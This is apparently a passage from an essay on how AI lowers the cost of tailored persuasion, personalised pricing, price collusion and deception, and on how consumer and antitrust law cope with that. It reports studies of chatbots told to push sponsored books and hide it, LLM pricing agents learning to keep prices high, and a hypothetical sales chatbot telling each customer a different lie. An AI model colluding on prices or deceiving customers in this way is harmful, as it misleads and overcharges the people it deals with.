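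Targeting services also make it cheap to find out which pitch works best. Magazine publishers used to test offers by post. One offered some people 56 issues for $65 and others 29 issues for $29.95, and the smaller offer brought in 35% more revenue. But publishers had to print and post every extra version. By 2016 the Trump campaign was testing as many as 175,000 Facebook advertisements a day, using software it had partly built itself. Facebook later offered small advertisers a similar tool, which can make 90 versions of an advertisement from five pictures, three headlines, three texts and two links, and test them automatically.

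These tests find the version that works best on average. Finding the best version for each person is much harder, because 200 facts about each person and 200 features of an advertisement make 40,000 possible pairings, and testing them all takes an enormous amount of data. An LLM can write a different message for each person without this testing.

### Does tailoring persuade?

Early experiments had mixed results on whether tailored messages work better. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones. In another study from that year, political messages tailored to people's age, sex and similar details were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stressed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that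 this result didn't show tailoring could never work.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Some opponents received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate, compared with a human opponent who had none of this information.

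| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal facts | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| GPT-4 without personal facts | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81% | +26% to +161% |

An 81% increase means odds of 1.81 to 1. So when a human and GPT-4 with personal facts were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time.

That comparison changes both the debater and the information, so measuring what the personal facts added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant, but it contained a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in the odds at 49%, with an interval from −3% to +128%, so the personal facts may have helped a great deal or not at all.

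*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of tailoring more precisely, with a much larger sample. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others were also trained on personal details such as age and party. Tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale, and no method added as much as one point.

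At least in politics, general persuasive skill mattered much more than information about the listener. A model told to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to supply facts and evidence added another 2.3. Software that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies increased the open models' effect by about the same amount. The models that used more facts also got more of them wrong.

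However, even the models without personal information could respond to what each person said, so the experiment measured what personal information adds to a conversation that is already partly tailored. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, probably in part because the models could answer each person's own objections. A seller may therefore gain more by getting a customer to talk than by buying data about them.

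Tailoring can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), an experiment on charity appeals, found that tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong type of person did worst. If a wrong guess about a person's type loses as much as a right one gains, tailoring is profitable only when the seller guesses right more than half the time.

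### A chatbot that recommends books

Findings about political persuasion may not apply well to shopping, since people hold political opinions more firmly than opinions about which novel to read. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an ebook from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models.

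| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share choosing one | Score for spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

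The score is an average across participants. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. A book picked at random would have been sponsored about 20% of the time.

Persuasion made a very large difference. The neutral chatbot could also suggest books to suit each shopper, but it did only slightly better than the search page. The warning and labels reduced the persuasive chatbot's influence by less than six percentage points, which could have been chance. Telling that chatbot to hide its aim made it less persuasive, but it still did much better than the search page.

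The stakes were low, though. When the researchers offered $1 instead of the book, about two-thirds of people took the dollar. It is probably easier to change somebody's mind about a free book than about a $1,000 sofa. The experiment also can't show how much of the effect came from tailoring, because the persuasive chatbot could adapt its arguments to what each shopper had said.

Even a small effect can be profitable if tailoring costs almost nothing. Suppose a generic message persuades 1% of a million people to buy, each sale brings a profit of $20, and tailoring raises sales by a twentieth, roughly the proportion Hackenburg and colleagues found for opinions. The seller gains 500 sales, worth $10,000. At $1 of labour per person, tailoring would cost $1 million. At 0.4 cents per person, the upper price for an AI-written email, it would cost $4,000 and leave an extra profit of $6,000.

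### One price or many

For the same reason, haggling over most goods used to cost too much. Suppose five people want a piece of software that costs nothing to copy, and each would pay a different amount. The seller can charge everyone $60, the most profitable single price, or estimate what each person would pay and charge 90% of that.

| Most the buyer would pay | Pays with one price | Pays with individual prices |
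|---|---|---|
| $20 | doesn't buy | $18 |
| $40 | doesn't buy | $36 |
| $60 | $60 | $54 |
| $80 | $60 | $72 |
| $100 | $60 | $90 |
| Seller's takings | $180 | $270 |

Individual prices raise the seller's revenue by half. Three of the five buyers are better off, including two who couldn't afford the software at the single price. But the buyers as a group are worse off. At the single price, the two buyers willing to pay the most pay $60 less in total than they were willing to. With individual prices, all five together pay only $30 less than they were willing to.

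If working out each price costs $20 in labour, individual pricing brings in at most $172 after that cost, and the seller earns more by charging everyone the same price. The labour cost therefore protects the buyers willing to pay $80 and $100 from higher individual prices, but the single price shuts out those who can pay only $20 or $40.

The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra studied pricing at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. They showed customers random prices and used the results to predict what different kinds of employer would pay. A better single price would raise a profit of $100 by 55%, to $155, and individual prices would raise it another 19%, to about $185. As with persuasion, most of the gain came from improving the single version offered to everyone. More than 60% of customers would benefit from individual prices, although customers as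 a whole would lose.

AI systems could also find out what people will pay by haggling with them. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that the best AI seller started far above its costs and came down gradually over several rounds. Buyers who resisted harder paid less. This kind of pricing doesn't necessarily favour people with less money, since a poor buyer who resists less may pay more than a rich one.

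Most models may not be good enough at haggling yet. In simulated negotiations, *PrefBench* (2026) found that AI sellers without special training tended to settle at once and earned much less than a simple rule that lowered the price step by step. This may not protect buyers for long, because a company could have the AI do the talking and use the simple rule to set the price.

### What companies already do

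In January 2025 the FTC published early findings from its study of companies that sell pricing software and advice. These companies had worked with at least 250 businesses, from grocers to clothing shops. Their tools could use a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements to decide which prices or offers to show. The FTC illustrated this with hypothetical examples, so the findings don't show how many people pay different prices because of these tools.

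In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative reported an experiment on the grocery delivery service Instacart. More than 400 volunteers checked prices for the same items at the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest.

Instacart said the differences came from random tests that used no personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. If its explanation is true, the prices weren't tailored to individuals. But a shop that wanted to charge each customer differently could also start with random prices, as Dubé and Misra did. No shopper could have discovered the differences alone, because each saw only one price.

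### False sales and unwelcome prices

*Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) describes a website that notices which item a shopper is looking at and announces a limited-time sale on it, perhaps with a countdown clock, when the item is always available at that price. This is plain deception, and data only helps the website target the right person. The law already forbids it, though a pitch that only one customer sees is hard to prove in court.

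Charging one customer $72 and another $54 involves no lie. American law generally allows it unless the seller discriminates on grounds such as race. Many people would dislike paying the higher price, but students and pensioners have long paid less than other customers, and few people call that cheating. (Prices can also rise for everyone when rivals share pricing software.)

Manipulation falls between honest persuasion and deception, because a true statement at a chosen moment can still lead people to buy things they later regret. The European Union's Digital Services Act bans website designs that deceive or manipulate users. Dickinson objects that this ban could forbid honest offers because they are very persuasive. Calo proposes that regulators intervene only where the interests of firms and consumers clearly conflict. That test would let a website enlarge its text for somebody with poor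 eyesight. It works less well for prices, because sellers always want higher prices and buyers want lower ones.

New York has chosen disclosure, and since November 2025 most businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price have had to say so next to the price. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment are a discouraging precedent, but a notice about a price may be more useful because a shopper who sees one can check the price on a friend's phone. Someone who sees a "Sponsored" label has no easy way to find out which book the chatbot would have recommended without the sponsor.

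Lawmakers in several states have proposed going further and banning prices based on personal data, at least for groceries. In the software example, a ban would save the last two buyers $42, but the third would pay $6 more and the first two would not buy the software. A narrower rule could ban price increases based on personal data but still allow discounts. Sellers might get around it by raising the list price to $100 and offering almost everyone a discount, so the rule would also need to require that a reasonable share of customers pay the list price.

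## Price collusion

A shop can charge one customer more than another only while no rival offers that customer a better deal. If the rivals all keep their prices high, every customer pays too much. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, since the prices can be genuine and the products exactly as described. Collusion belongs with the other cases because it was also hard and expensive, and software is making it easier.

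Rivals who agree on a price form a cartel, which is a crime in the United States. Tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without any communication or agreement, is generally legal.

### What a cartel has to pay for

George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) describes the difficulties of colluding. The members of a cartel usually have to agree on more than a single price. Cement makers, for example, would have to agree on the price of each grade, the delivery charges and the discount for large orders.

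Once the members of a cartel agree on terms, each can gain by secretly breaking them, so the cartel also has to detect cheating. Stigler thought this was the central problem. A firm that loses a customer can't easily tell whether a rival cut its price or the customer left for some other reason. He noticed that governments made cheating easier to detect by opening sealed bids in public, which showed every bidder what the others had bid. Once the cartel detects a cheat, it must punish it, usually with price cuts that cost the other members money too.

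Economists later put the temptation to cheat and the threat of punishment into one condition. Let *N* be a firm's profit per period when the firms compete, *C* its profit when they collude, and *D* its profit in a period when it undercuts the others. Let *δ* be the weight the firm puts on the next period, so that if *δ* is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. Suppose that undercutting once ends the collusion for good. The firm gains *D* − *C* immediately, then loses *C* − *N* in every later period. Those losses are worth *δ*(*C* − *N*) / (1 − *δ*) today. The firm keeps its price high if they are at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

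*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*).

Suppose two equal sellers of the same product can make $100 per period by colluding, or $50 each. A seller who undercuts by a cent takes almost the whole $100. If they compete, the price falls to cost and neither makes anything. For collusion to last, each must then give the next period a weight of at least (100 − 50) / (100 − 0), or 1/2. With five sellers, each gets only $20 from colluding but can still take almost $100 by undercutting, so the required weight rises to 80/100, or 4/5.

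The period is the time rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. Suppose a firm values a dollar of profit a year from now at 70 cents, because of interest and the risk that the market will change. The table shows how many equal sellers could keep colluding at different response times.

| Time before rivals respond | Weight on the next period | Most sellers who can collude |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 0.70 | 3 |
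| A month | 0.971 | 34 |
| A day | 0.999 | 1,023 |

In practice, 1,023 sellers would never agree on the terms of a cartel, but the table shows how much slow price checks can protect consumers. If rivals respond within a day, a seller who undercuts the cartel has almost no time to profit from it.

The calculation also assumes that rivals always notice a cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, work out what happens when they notice only with probability *ρ*. The required weight becomes

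(*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *C* + *ρ*(*C* − *N*)).

With two sellers, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 1/2 when a rival always notices cheating to 10/11 when the rival notices one time in ten. A firm's temptation to cheat therefore depends on how good its rival's data is.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts require proof of some agreement. Two petrol station owners who meet and settle on a price can go to prison. They break no law if each watches the other's sign and decides that a price war would be pointless, though drivers may pay just as much.

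Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, defended this distinction in 1962. He argued that a firm with few rivals can't sensibly set a price without considering how they will respond, so a court could hardly order it to ignore them. If a concentrated industry kept prices high, Turner thought it made more sense to break up the companies.

Richard Posner, then a law professor, disagreed in 1969. He argued that tacit collusion is a choice and takes effort. A firm that raises its price in the hope that others will follow is in effect making an offer, and the others accept by following. He concluded that a large enough penalty could deter them, and that Section 1 was broad enough to provide one.

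The courts largely took Turner's side, and in 2015 so did Posner, by then an appeals judge. He ruled for mobile phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages, and wrote that tacit collusion does not violate the Act.

Turner's argument about what a court could order would hold even if tacit collusion were common, but tolerance of this gap in the law may have depended on such collusion being rare. If only two or three sellers of a standard product could manage it, leaving it alone did limited damage. It is hard to prove that judges relied on this, but the rule would have been much harder to defend if 30 shops in a city could have done the same.

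In this respect tacit collusion is closer to Surden's closed bag than fraud is, because it stayed uncommon mostly through being difficult.

### How airlines negotiated through a fare database

An earlier computer system had already made collusion easier. In the 1980s, U.S. airlines sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they jointly owned. The company sent the fares to travel agents' computers and to the other airlines at least once a day.

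An airline could file a fare increase that would start in two weeks, then watch what its rivals filed. The increase went ahead if they matched it; otherwise, the airline withdrew or changed it before losing any passengers. This made it very easy for airlines to agree on fares.

The database also helped airlines punish price cuts. If one airline cut fares on a route that mattered to a second, the second could cut fares on one of the first airline's important routes and mark both fares with the same code to show they were connected. It could withdraw its cut once the first airline did the same.

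The Justice Department sued eight airlines and the publishing company in 1992. It estimated that the practice might have cost travellers as much as $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992. Two airlines settled at once and the others in 1994. The settlements stopped the airlines from announcing most fare increases in advance and from using codes to connect fares on different routes. An airline could still raise a fare, but it risked losing passengers while it waited to see whether others would follow.

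That was a sensible way to make collusion somewhat harder again while leaving travel agents with up-to-date fares, but it may not have worked for long. The economist Amalia Miller found in 2010 that fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement. Airlines still had daily information on each other's current fares, so they could spot a price cut as quickly as before.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

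At the airlines, people read the fares and decided what to file. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could learn to collude without human involvement. Two programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. They used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and gradually favours those that have produced the highest rewards. The programs couldn't exchange messages, and nobody instructed them to collude.

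They still earned about 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated, and both then gradually returned to the high price. So the programs had learned to punish price cuts as well as to charge high prices. Even with four programs in the market, they gained more than half of the extra profit.

However, learning this took about 850,000 rounds on average. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but it would have to guess how its real rivals behave.

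LLMs don't have to learn about pricing from scratch, because their training text includes plenty about pricing and competition. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices against a copy of itself. The models settled on prices above the competitive level, and the size of the gap changed with the wording of their instructions. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claim to have run the first experiment on whether LLMs collude on prices without being told to.

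Keppo and colleagues then asked whether this would persist if the companies using such models differed. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, that was small enough to run locally. In each round, the model received up to 100 rounds of its own prices, sales and profits, and usually its rival's past prices. It then set a price and wrote down its reasons and a plan. The product cost $1 to supply. Competition between two sellers would put the price at $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge $1.92.

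The researchers ran each test ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. A "patient" model had instructions to consider future profits, while a "myopic" one considered only the current round.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two myopic models | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient models | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two models, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
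| Patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller patient models | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient models | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient models | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient models | $1.51 | 3% |

The two patient models took an average of 195 rounds to settle, or about six and a half months if they changed prices daily. One model's stated reason for pricing just below its rival was to avoid "a potential price war". The 22% higher price raised the seller's margin over the $1 cost by about 70%, from 47 cents to 80 cents.

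Differences between sellers usually brought the price down, as the theory predicts. A myopic model can't credibly threaten to punish a rival later, and a model that can't see its rival's prices has trouble detecting a cut. But when the models differed in size, the smaller one followed the larger one's lead, and the price stayed almost as high as with two equal models.

The results for four and five sellers are less reassuring than they look in the last column, because every price there is measured against the competitive price for two sellers, and more sellers should bring that price down. If the demand formula stayed the same, five competing sellers would charge about $1.31. The five models never settled on a common price, and even the lowest price among them averaged $1.51 at the end, about 15% higher. The cause could be slow learning rather than collusion, but customers would pay more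 in both cases.

The experiment is a simulation, and ten runs per test are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. Keppo and colleagues point out that companies have only recently begun using LLMs to set prices, so there is little public data on the results. Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market concerns older software. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Every station must report its price changes to a government database almost immediately, so that drivers can compare prices. The database also lets each station watch its rivals' prices, much as Stigler's public bids did.

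The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often, in smaller steps, and responding faster to rivals. In the 2020 version of the study, adoption raised the margins of stations with nearby competitors by 9% on average. There was no such increase at stations without nearby competitors, which counts against the idea that the software just made stations better at pricing.

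In places with only two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted the software, but they rose by 28% when both did, starting about a year later. That delay is consistent with the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. The results also show that collusion by software can be fragile outside a simulation, since one station that kept its old methods was enough to prevent the increase.

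The researchers had to infer which stations used the software, which is a weakness. Stations may also have bought it while changing their strategy for other reasons, though the researchers tried to correct for that by using adoption decisions across whole brands. Still, I find the difference between markets with one adopter and those with two hard to explain without some effect on competition.

### RealPage and the rent on an apartment

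The largest American dispute involves RealPage, a Texas company that sells landlords software that recommends rents each day. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that competing landlords supplied confidential information about their leases and that the software used it to recommend rents to all of them.

If so, RealPage cut two of Stigler's costs. Its recommendations gave landlords terms they didn't have to negotiate, and its data helped them see what competitors were doing. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information* adds that some RealPage features limited rent cuts and rival property managers shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted.

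Landlords didn't have to follow the recommendations, Newsday notes. This is a real difficulty for the case, because a group whose members can ignore the price doesn't look much like a cartel. But the federal agencies have argued in other cases that using a shared algorithm can be illegal even if it sets only a starting price and competitors end up charging different amounts, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust implications of algorithmic pricing* (2025). A starting price that is $100 too high can raise rents even if landlords sometimes take off $30.

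RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage's software can no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. The company can still train its models on such data, but only if it is at least 12 months old, and the models can't estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

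The 12-month rule restores the delay that used to make cheating on a cartel worthwhile. In the earlier table, lengthening the response time from a day to a year cuts the number of sellers who can collude from 1,023 to three. The real effect will be much smaller, because landlords can still see the rents their competitors advertise, though advertisements don't show the rents tenants agree to pay.

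Renters brought their own cases against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court in Tennessee approved settlements of those claims in October 2026. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement site, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group).

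*Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) cites a Biden administration estimate that pricing algorithms cost renters in affected apartments an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in 2023. The settlements cover more than seven years of rent but would repay only about five weeks of that extra cost. If the estimate is roughly right, the payments are a weak deterrent, though the landlords also had to change their practices.

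Some public cases continue. In July 2026 the Tennessee court ruled that the attorneys general of D.C. and four states could seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents, whose claims the private settlements had covered (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). A judge has cancelled D.C.'s March 2027 trial date.

### The Las Vegas hotels

Using the same software as a competitor isn't enough to break the law. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from the same company. They first alleged that the hotels had agreed with one another to use it and follow its prices. In the opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, the appeals court wrote that such an agreement would "undoubtedly" be illegal. But the trial court had dismissed the claim, and the guests dropped it on appeal.

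The guests argued instead that the separate licences had together raised room prices. In August 2025 the appeals court rejected this argument too. MLex's *Las Vegas hotels, Cendyn get dismissal of US price-fixing claims affirmed* (2025) explains that the guests needed to show how the licences themselves restrained competition. It was not enough that several hotels had chosen the same supplier and prices had then risen.

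The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI asks en banc Ninth Circuit to reconsider panel's algorithmic collusion opinion* (2025) objected that the guests had alleged the software used the hotels' private information and led them to leave more rooms empty at higher prices. The court's rule makes such cases hard to bring, because guests can't see what a program does with a hotel's data. But a rule that treated higher prices as enough to prove a violation would be worse, because a hotel could break the law by buying a popular program before a busy season.

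### Software can cut rents too

Landlords and hotels have a good reason, unrelated to their rivals, to use pricing software. An empty apartment earns nothing, and a manager who reviews rents twice a year may take months to notice that demand has fallen. A program that detects the drop in a week can cut the rent and fill the apartment sooner. Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al* reports that the court found the pricing service helped hotels compete.

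The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found evidence for both sides in American apartment buildings between 2005 and 2019. In good times, rents rose more in buildings with pricing software than in other buildings, and in bad times they fell more. But in areas where more landlords used the software, rents were higher overall. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month per apartment, just over a third of the Biden administration's figure.

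The defence is right that the software lowers some rents, but this doesn't settle whether rivals should share it. A program could follow demand using one landlord's own vacancies and enquiries. Regulators need to know how much accuracy it would lose without competitors' private records, and whether that loss would cost tenants more than the $25.

### California, New York and the cities

Since January 2026, California's antitrust law has barred companies in any industry from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. The law also lets plaintiffs begin a case without alleging facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. This helps plaintiffs because the evidence is usually inside the software, which they can inspect only after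 a judge lets the case proceed.

New York went further, but only for housing. Its law, which was due to take effect in December 2025, bans software that gathers information from several landlords and recommends rents or other lease terms, even if the information is public. It also bars landlords from setting rents by following such recommendations.

RealPage sued, and on September 29, 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the part of New York's law that applies to landlords. She treated a rent recommendation as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects to some extent, so a state can restrict it only if the restriction fits its purpose reasonably well (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). She called the decision a "close call". New York has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage has urged her not to (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo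 For Blocked Software Law*).

Several cities have their own bans. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic rent pricing litigation expands under new state and local laws* (2026) lists fines of up to $2,000 a day in Jersey City and $7,500 per violation in Seattle. If other courts follow the New York decision, some of these laws may be vulnerable too.

The constitutional test resembles Surden's test of least constraint, and New York's law does poorly on it because the law restricts landlords from relying on programs that read public advertisements, which landlords have always done by hand. The Justice Department's settlement restricts less because it focuses on private data.

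But a rule about private data would not affect the German petrol stations, which could get their rivals' prices from a public database. Their programs didn't need an agreement either. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed banning pricing programs that have learned to collude, whether or not anyone agreed to use them that way. This gets around much of Turner's objection, because a court can order a company to change its software even if it can't order a manager to forget a rival's price. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, another model, GPT-5-mini, responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion.

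A regulator could test a pricing program as Calvano and colleagues did, by running it in a simulated market, cutting a rival's price and seeing whether the program retaliates. Retaliation would be hard to tell from ordinary competition, since an honest seller also cuts its price when a rival does. One clue would be whether the program then raises its price again. A competitor has no reason to do that just because the rival has stopped undercutting it, unless it expects the rival to raise its price too.

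## Laws and habits of trust that assumed deception was expensive

The rule that tolerates parallel pricing did limited harm while few markets could sustain high prices without an agreement. The general law against deceiving customers similarly depends on deception being expensive. It forbids almost every lie a seller can tell, but the usual ways of noticing, proving and punishing a lie work best when the seller tells everyone the same one.

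### When everyone saw the same advertisement

A company launching a new watch used to advertise it in newspapers or on television, which, as Dickinson notes, was expensive and hard to aim at particular people. Rivals, journalists and government lawyers also saw the ads, and any of them might know that a watch advertised as waterproof wasn't. This publicity was, in Surden's terms, a by-product of the technology. No law had to require it, because sellers couldn't afford to reach a mass audience privately.

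A tailored message may reach only the customer it was written for. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets other people see some of these messages by requiring the largest platforms to keep public archives of the advertisements they show. But those archives don't show what a shop's chatbot tells a customer privately.

### A legal test for one message and many readers

American law treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase. European law uses the standard of the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed and observant. Both tests suit an advertisement that millions of people see, because a few of them will misread even an honest one, and the seller shouldn't be liable for every odd misreading.

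The test works less well if the seller can choose who sees which message. A seller might have 50 misleading messages, each of which fools a different 2% of shoppers. If everyone sees the same message, it fools only 2% of them, and a court may well decide that a reasonable person would have understood it. If the seller shows each shopper the message that fools them, everyone is misled, even though each message would still fool only 2% of an ordinary sample of shoppers.

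When a message is aimed at a particular group, such as children or people with a certain illness, courts and regulators can adjust the test to ask how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. This helps when the group is large enough to describe, but not when the seller has picked people by a combination of browsing habits that nobody can name.

No seller can match messages to people as perfectly as in the example, and the experiments on political persuasion found that personal data added little. But tailoring can help a seller in court even if it doesn't make the messages more persuasive, because they only have to differ.

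Willis (2020) explains in *Deception by Design* why deception is hard to prove when sellers tailor their messages. Lawyers usually prove deception by showing an advertisement to a judge, an expert or a group of test subjects. The most respected method is a randomised experiment that measures how many people the advertisement misleads. With tailored messages, lawyers can't find test subjects who resemble the original customers in the ways that mattered. They also can't recreate the moment when the message arrived, which the seller may have chosen because the customer was tired or in a hurry.

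Evidence of intent may also be missing. Most American consumer statutes don't require proof of intent, but an email in which a manager proposes misleading customers is powerful evidence. A program that tests thousands of designs and keeps the most profitable can arrive at a deceptive one without anyone proposing it. Willis argues that if deception is profitable, a program built only to maximise profit will inevitably deceive.

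### A hundred thousand different lies

Suppose a seller takes in $4 million by using a chatbot to sell a worthless $40 gadget to 100,000 people. The chatbot tells each of them a different lie about what the gadget does.

A lawyer who represents a single customer for a third of a $40 recovery would earn about $13. Dickinson (2024), in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, thinks even much larger losses are too small to support a lawsuit. His example is a credit-repair company that charged $1,500 and, according to a government complaint, filed false identity-theft reports for its customers.

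State law can make small claims worthwhile. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, find that many states' consumer statutes let consumers who win recover their lawyers' fees, and many also set minimum damages. Only five states forbid recovery of fees, while two make consumers who lose pay the other side's fees. Dickinson writes that winning consumers typically can't recover their fees, but the case he cites concerns ordinary fraud.

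These provisions could greatly increase the gadget seller's losses. If 1,143 customers win and each gets back $40, the seller loses about $46,000, or just over 1% of its takings. If each win costs the seller $500 in minimum damages and $3,000 in lawyers' fees, the total is $4 million. But those customers must realise that the chatbot lied, and they must be free to sue. By one estimate that Dickinson cites, contracts that require private arbitration cover more than 60% of American online sales.

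A class action lets one customer sue on behalf of all. If a company told 100,000 customers the same lie and each lost $40, a class action would combine claims too small to pursue alone into a $4 million case, and a lawyer who received a quarter of that would earn $1 million. The federal rule on class actions requires a question of law or fact that the whole class shares. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million female employees sue together over pay and promotion. Local managers had made the decisions, and the Court saw no common answer to why each woman had been disadvantaged.

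The gadget seller would make a similar argument about its 100,000 conversations. The customers could reply that they all dealt with one program, and that its instructions raise a question common to all their claims. A judge might accept this if the seller had instructed the program to say whatever would close the sale, but would be harder to persuade if the seller had instructed it only to maximise sales. The contract might also forbid class actions, as consumer contracts at 78 of the 100 largest American companies did in a 2019 count.

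The FTC avoids most of these obstacles. It doesn't need a judge's permission to act for a group, and an arbitration clause doesn't bind it. It can also demand the seller's records before filing a case, whereas a customer must usually make a plausible claim before seeing any.

With those records, the variety of the lies matters less. Willis considered it impracticable to analyse even a representative sample of tailored messages, and it still is if each message needs its own experiment. But to find plain falsehoods, FTC staff could check 400 randomly chosen conversations against what the gadget does, and an AI system could read all 100,000. Claims that are literally true but misleading would still be hard to assess.

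Getting customers' money back became harder for the FTC in 2021. For decades it had gone straight to federal court and obtained refunds under a part of its statute that mentions only injunctions, which are orders to stop. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital v. FTC* that this part didn't authorise such payments. The case concerned a payday lender, Scott Tucker, whose companies had made more than 5 million loans with misleading terms. A lower court had ordered him and his companies to pay $1.27 billion.

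The FTC can still get refunds by a slower route. It must first win a case before its own administrative judges, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A seller could respond that nobody at the company knew what the chatbot was saying. If the seller broke a specific FTC rule, such as the one on fake reviews, the agency can ask a court for refunds directly.

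| Who acts | Everybody heard the same lie | Everybody heard a different lie |
|---|---|---|
| One customer | $40 at stake, more where state law sets a minimum | The same |
| A class of customers | $4 million at stake, unless the contract forbids it | The judge may find no common question |
| The FTC | Can stop the sales; refunds are slow unless a specific rule applies | The same, but needs the seller's records |
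| A state attorney general | Can seek refunds and penalties | The same, but needs the seller's records |

State attorneys general kept their powers after *AMG Capital*. But if the gadget's customers were spread evenly across 50 states, each state's residents would have lost only $80,000, which may be too little for any attorney general to make the case a priority.

### Waiting for complaints

Regulators learn about most frauds from victims. If one gadget customer in ten realises that the chatbot lied, and one in 20 of those complains, the FTC receives 500 complaints. Each describes a different lie, but they all name the same seller, so an analyst could still spot the pattern. If the seller used 100 trade names, each name would appear in about five complaints.

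The FTC also receives far more complaints than it can investigate. Reports of online fraud rose from 181,297 in 2019 to 358,882 in 2023, according to Dickinson, while the agency could pursue only a few dozen cases a year. If it brought 36, that would be about one for every 10,000 reports. This ratio understates enforcement, because one case can cover thousands of victims. Still, waiting for complaints works best against a few large offenders, and many small ones can operate when deception takes little money or effort.

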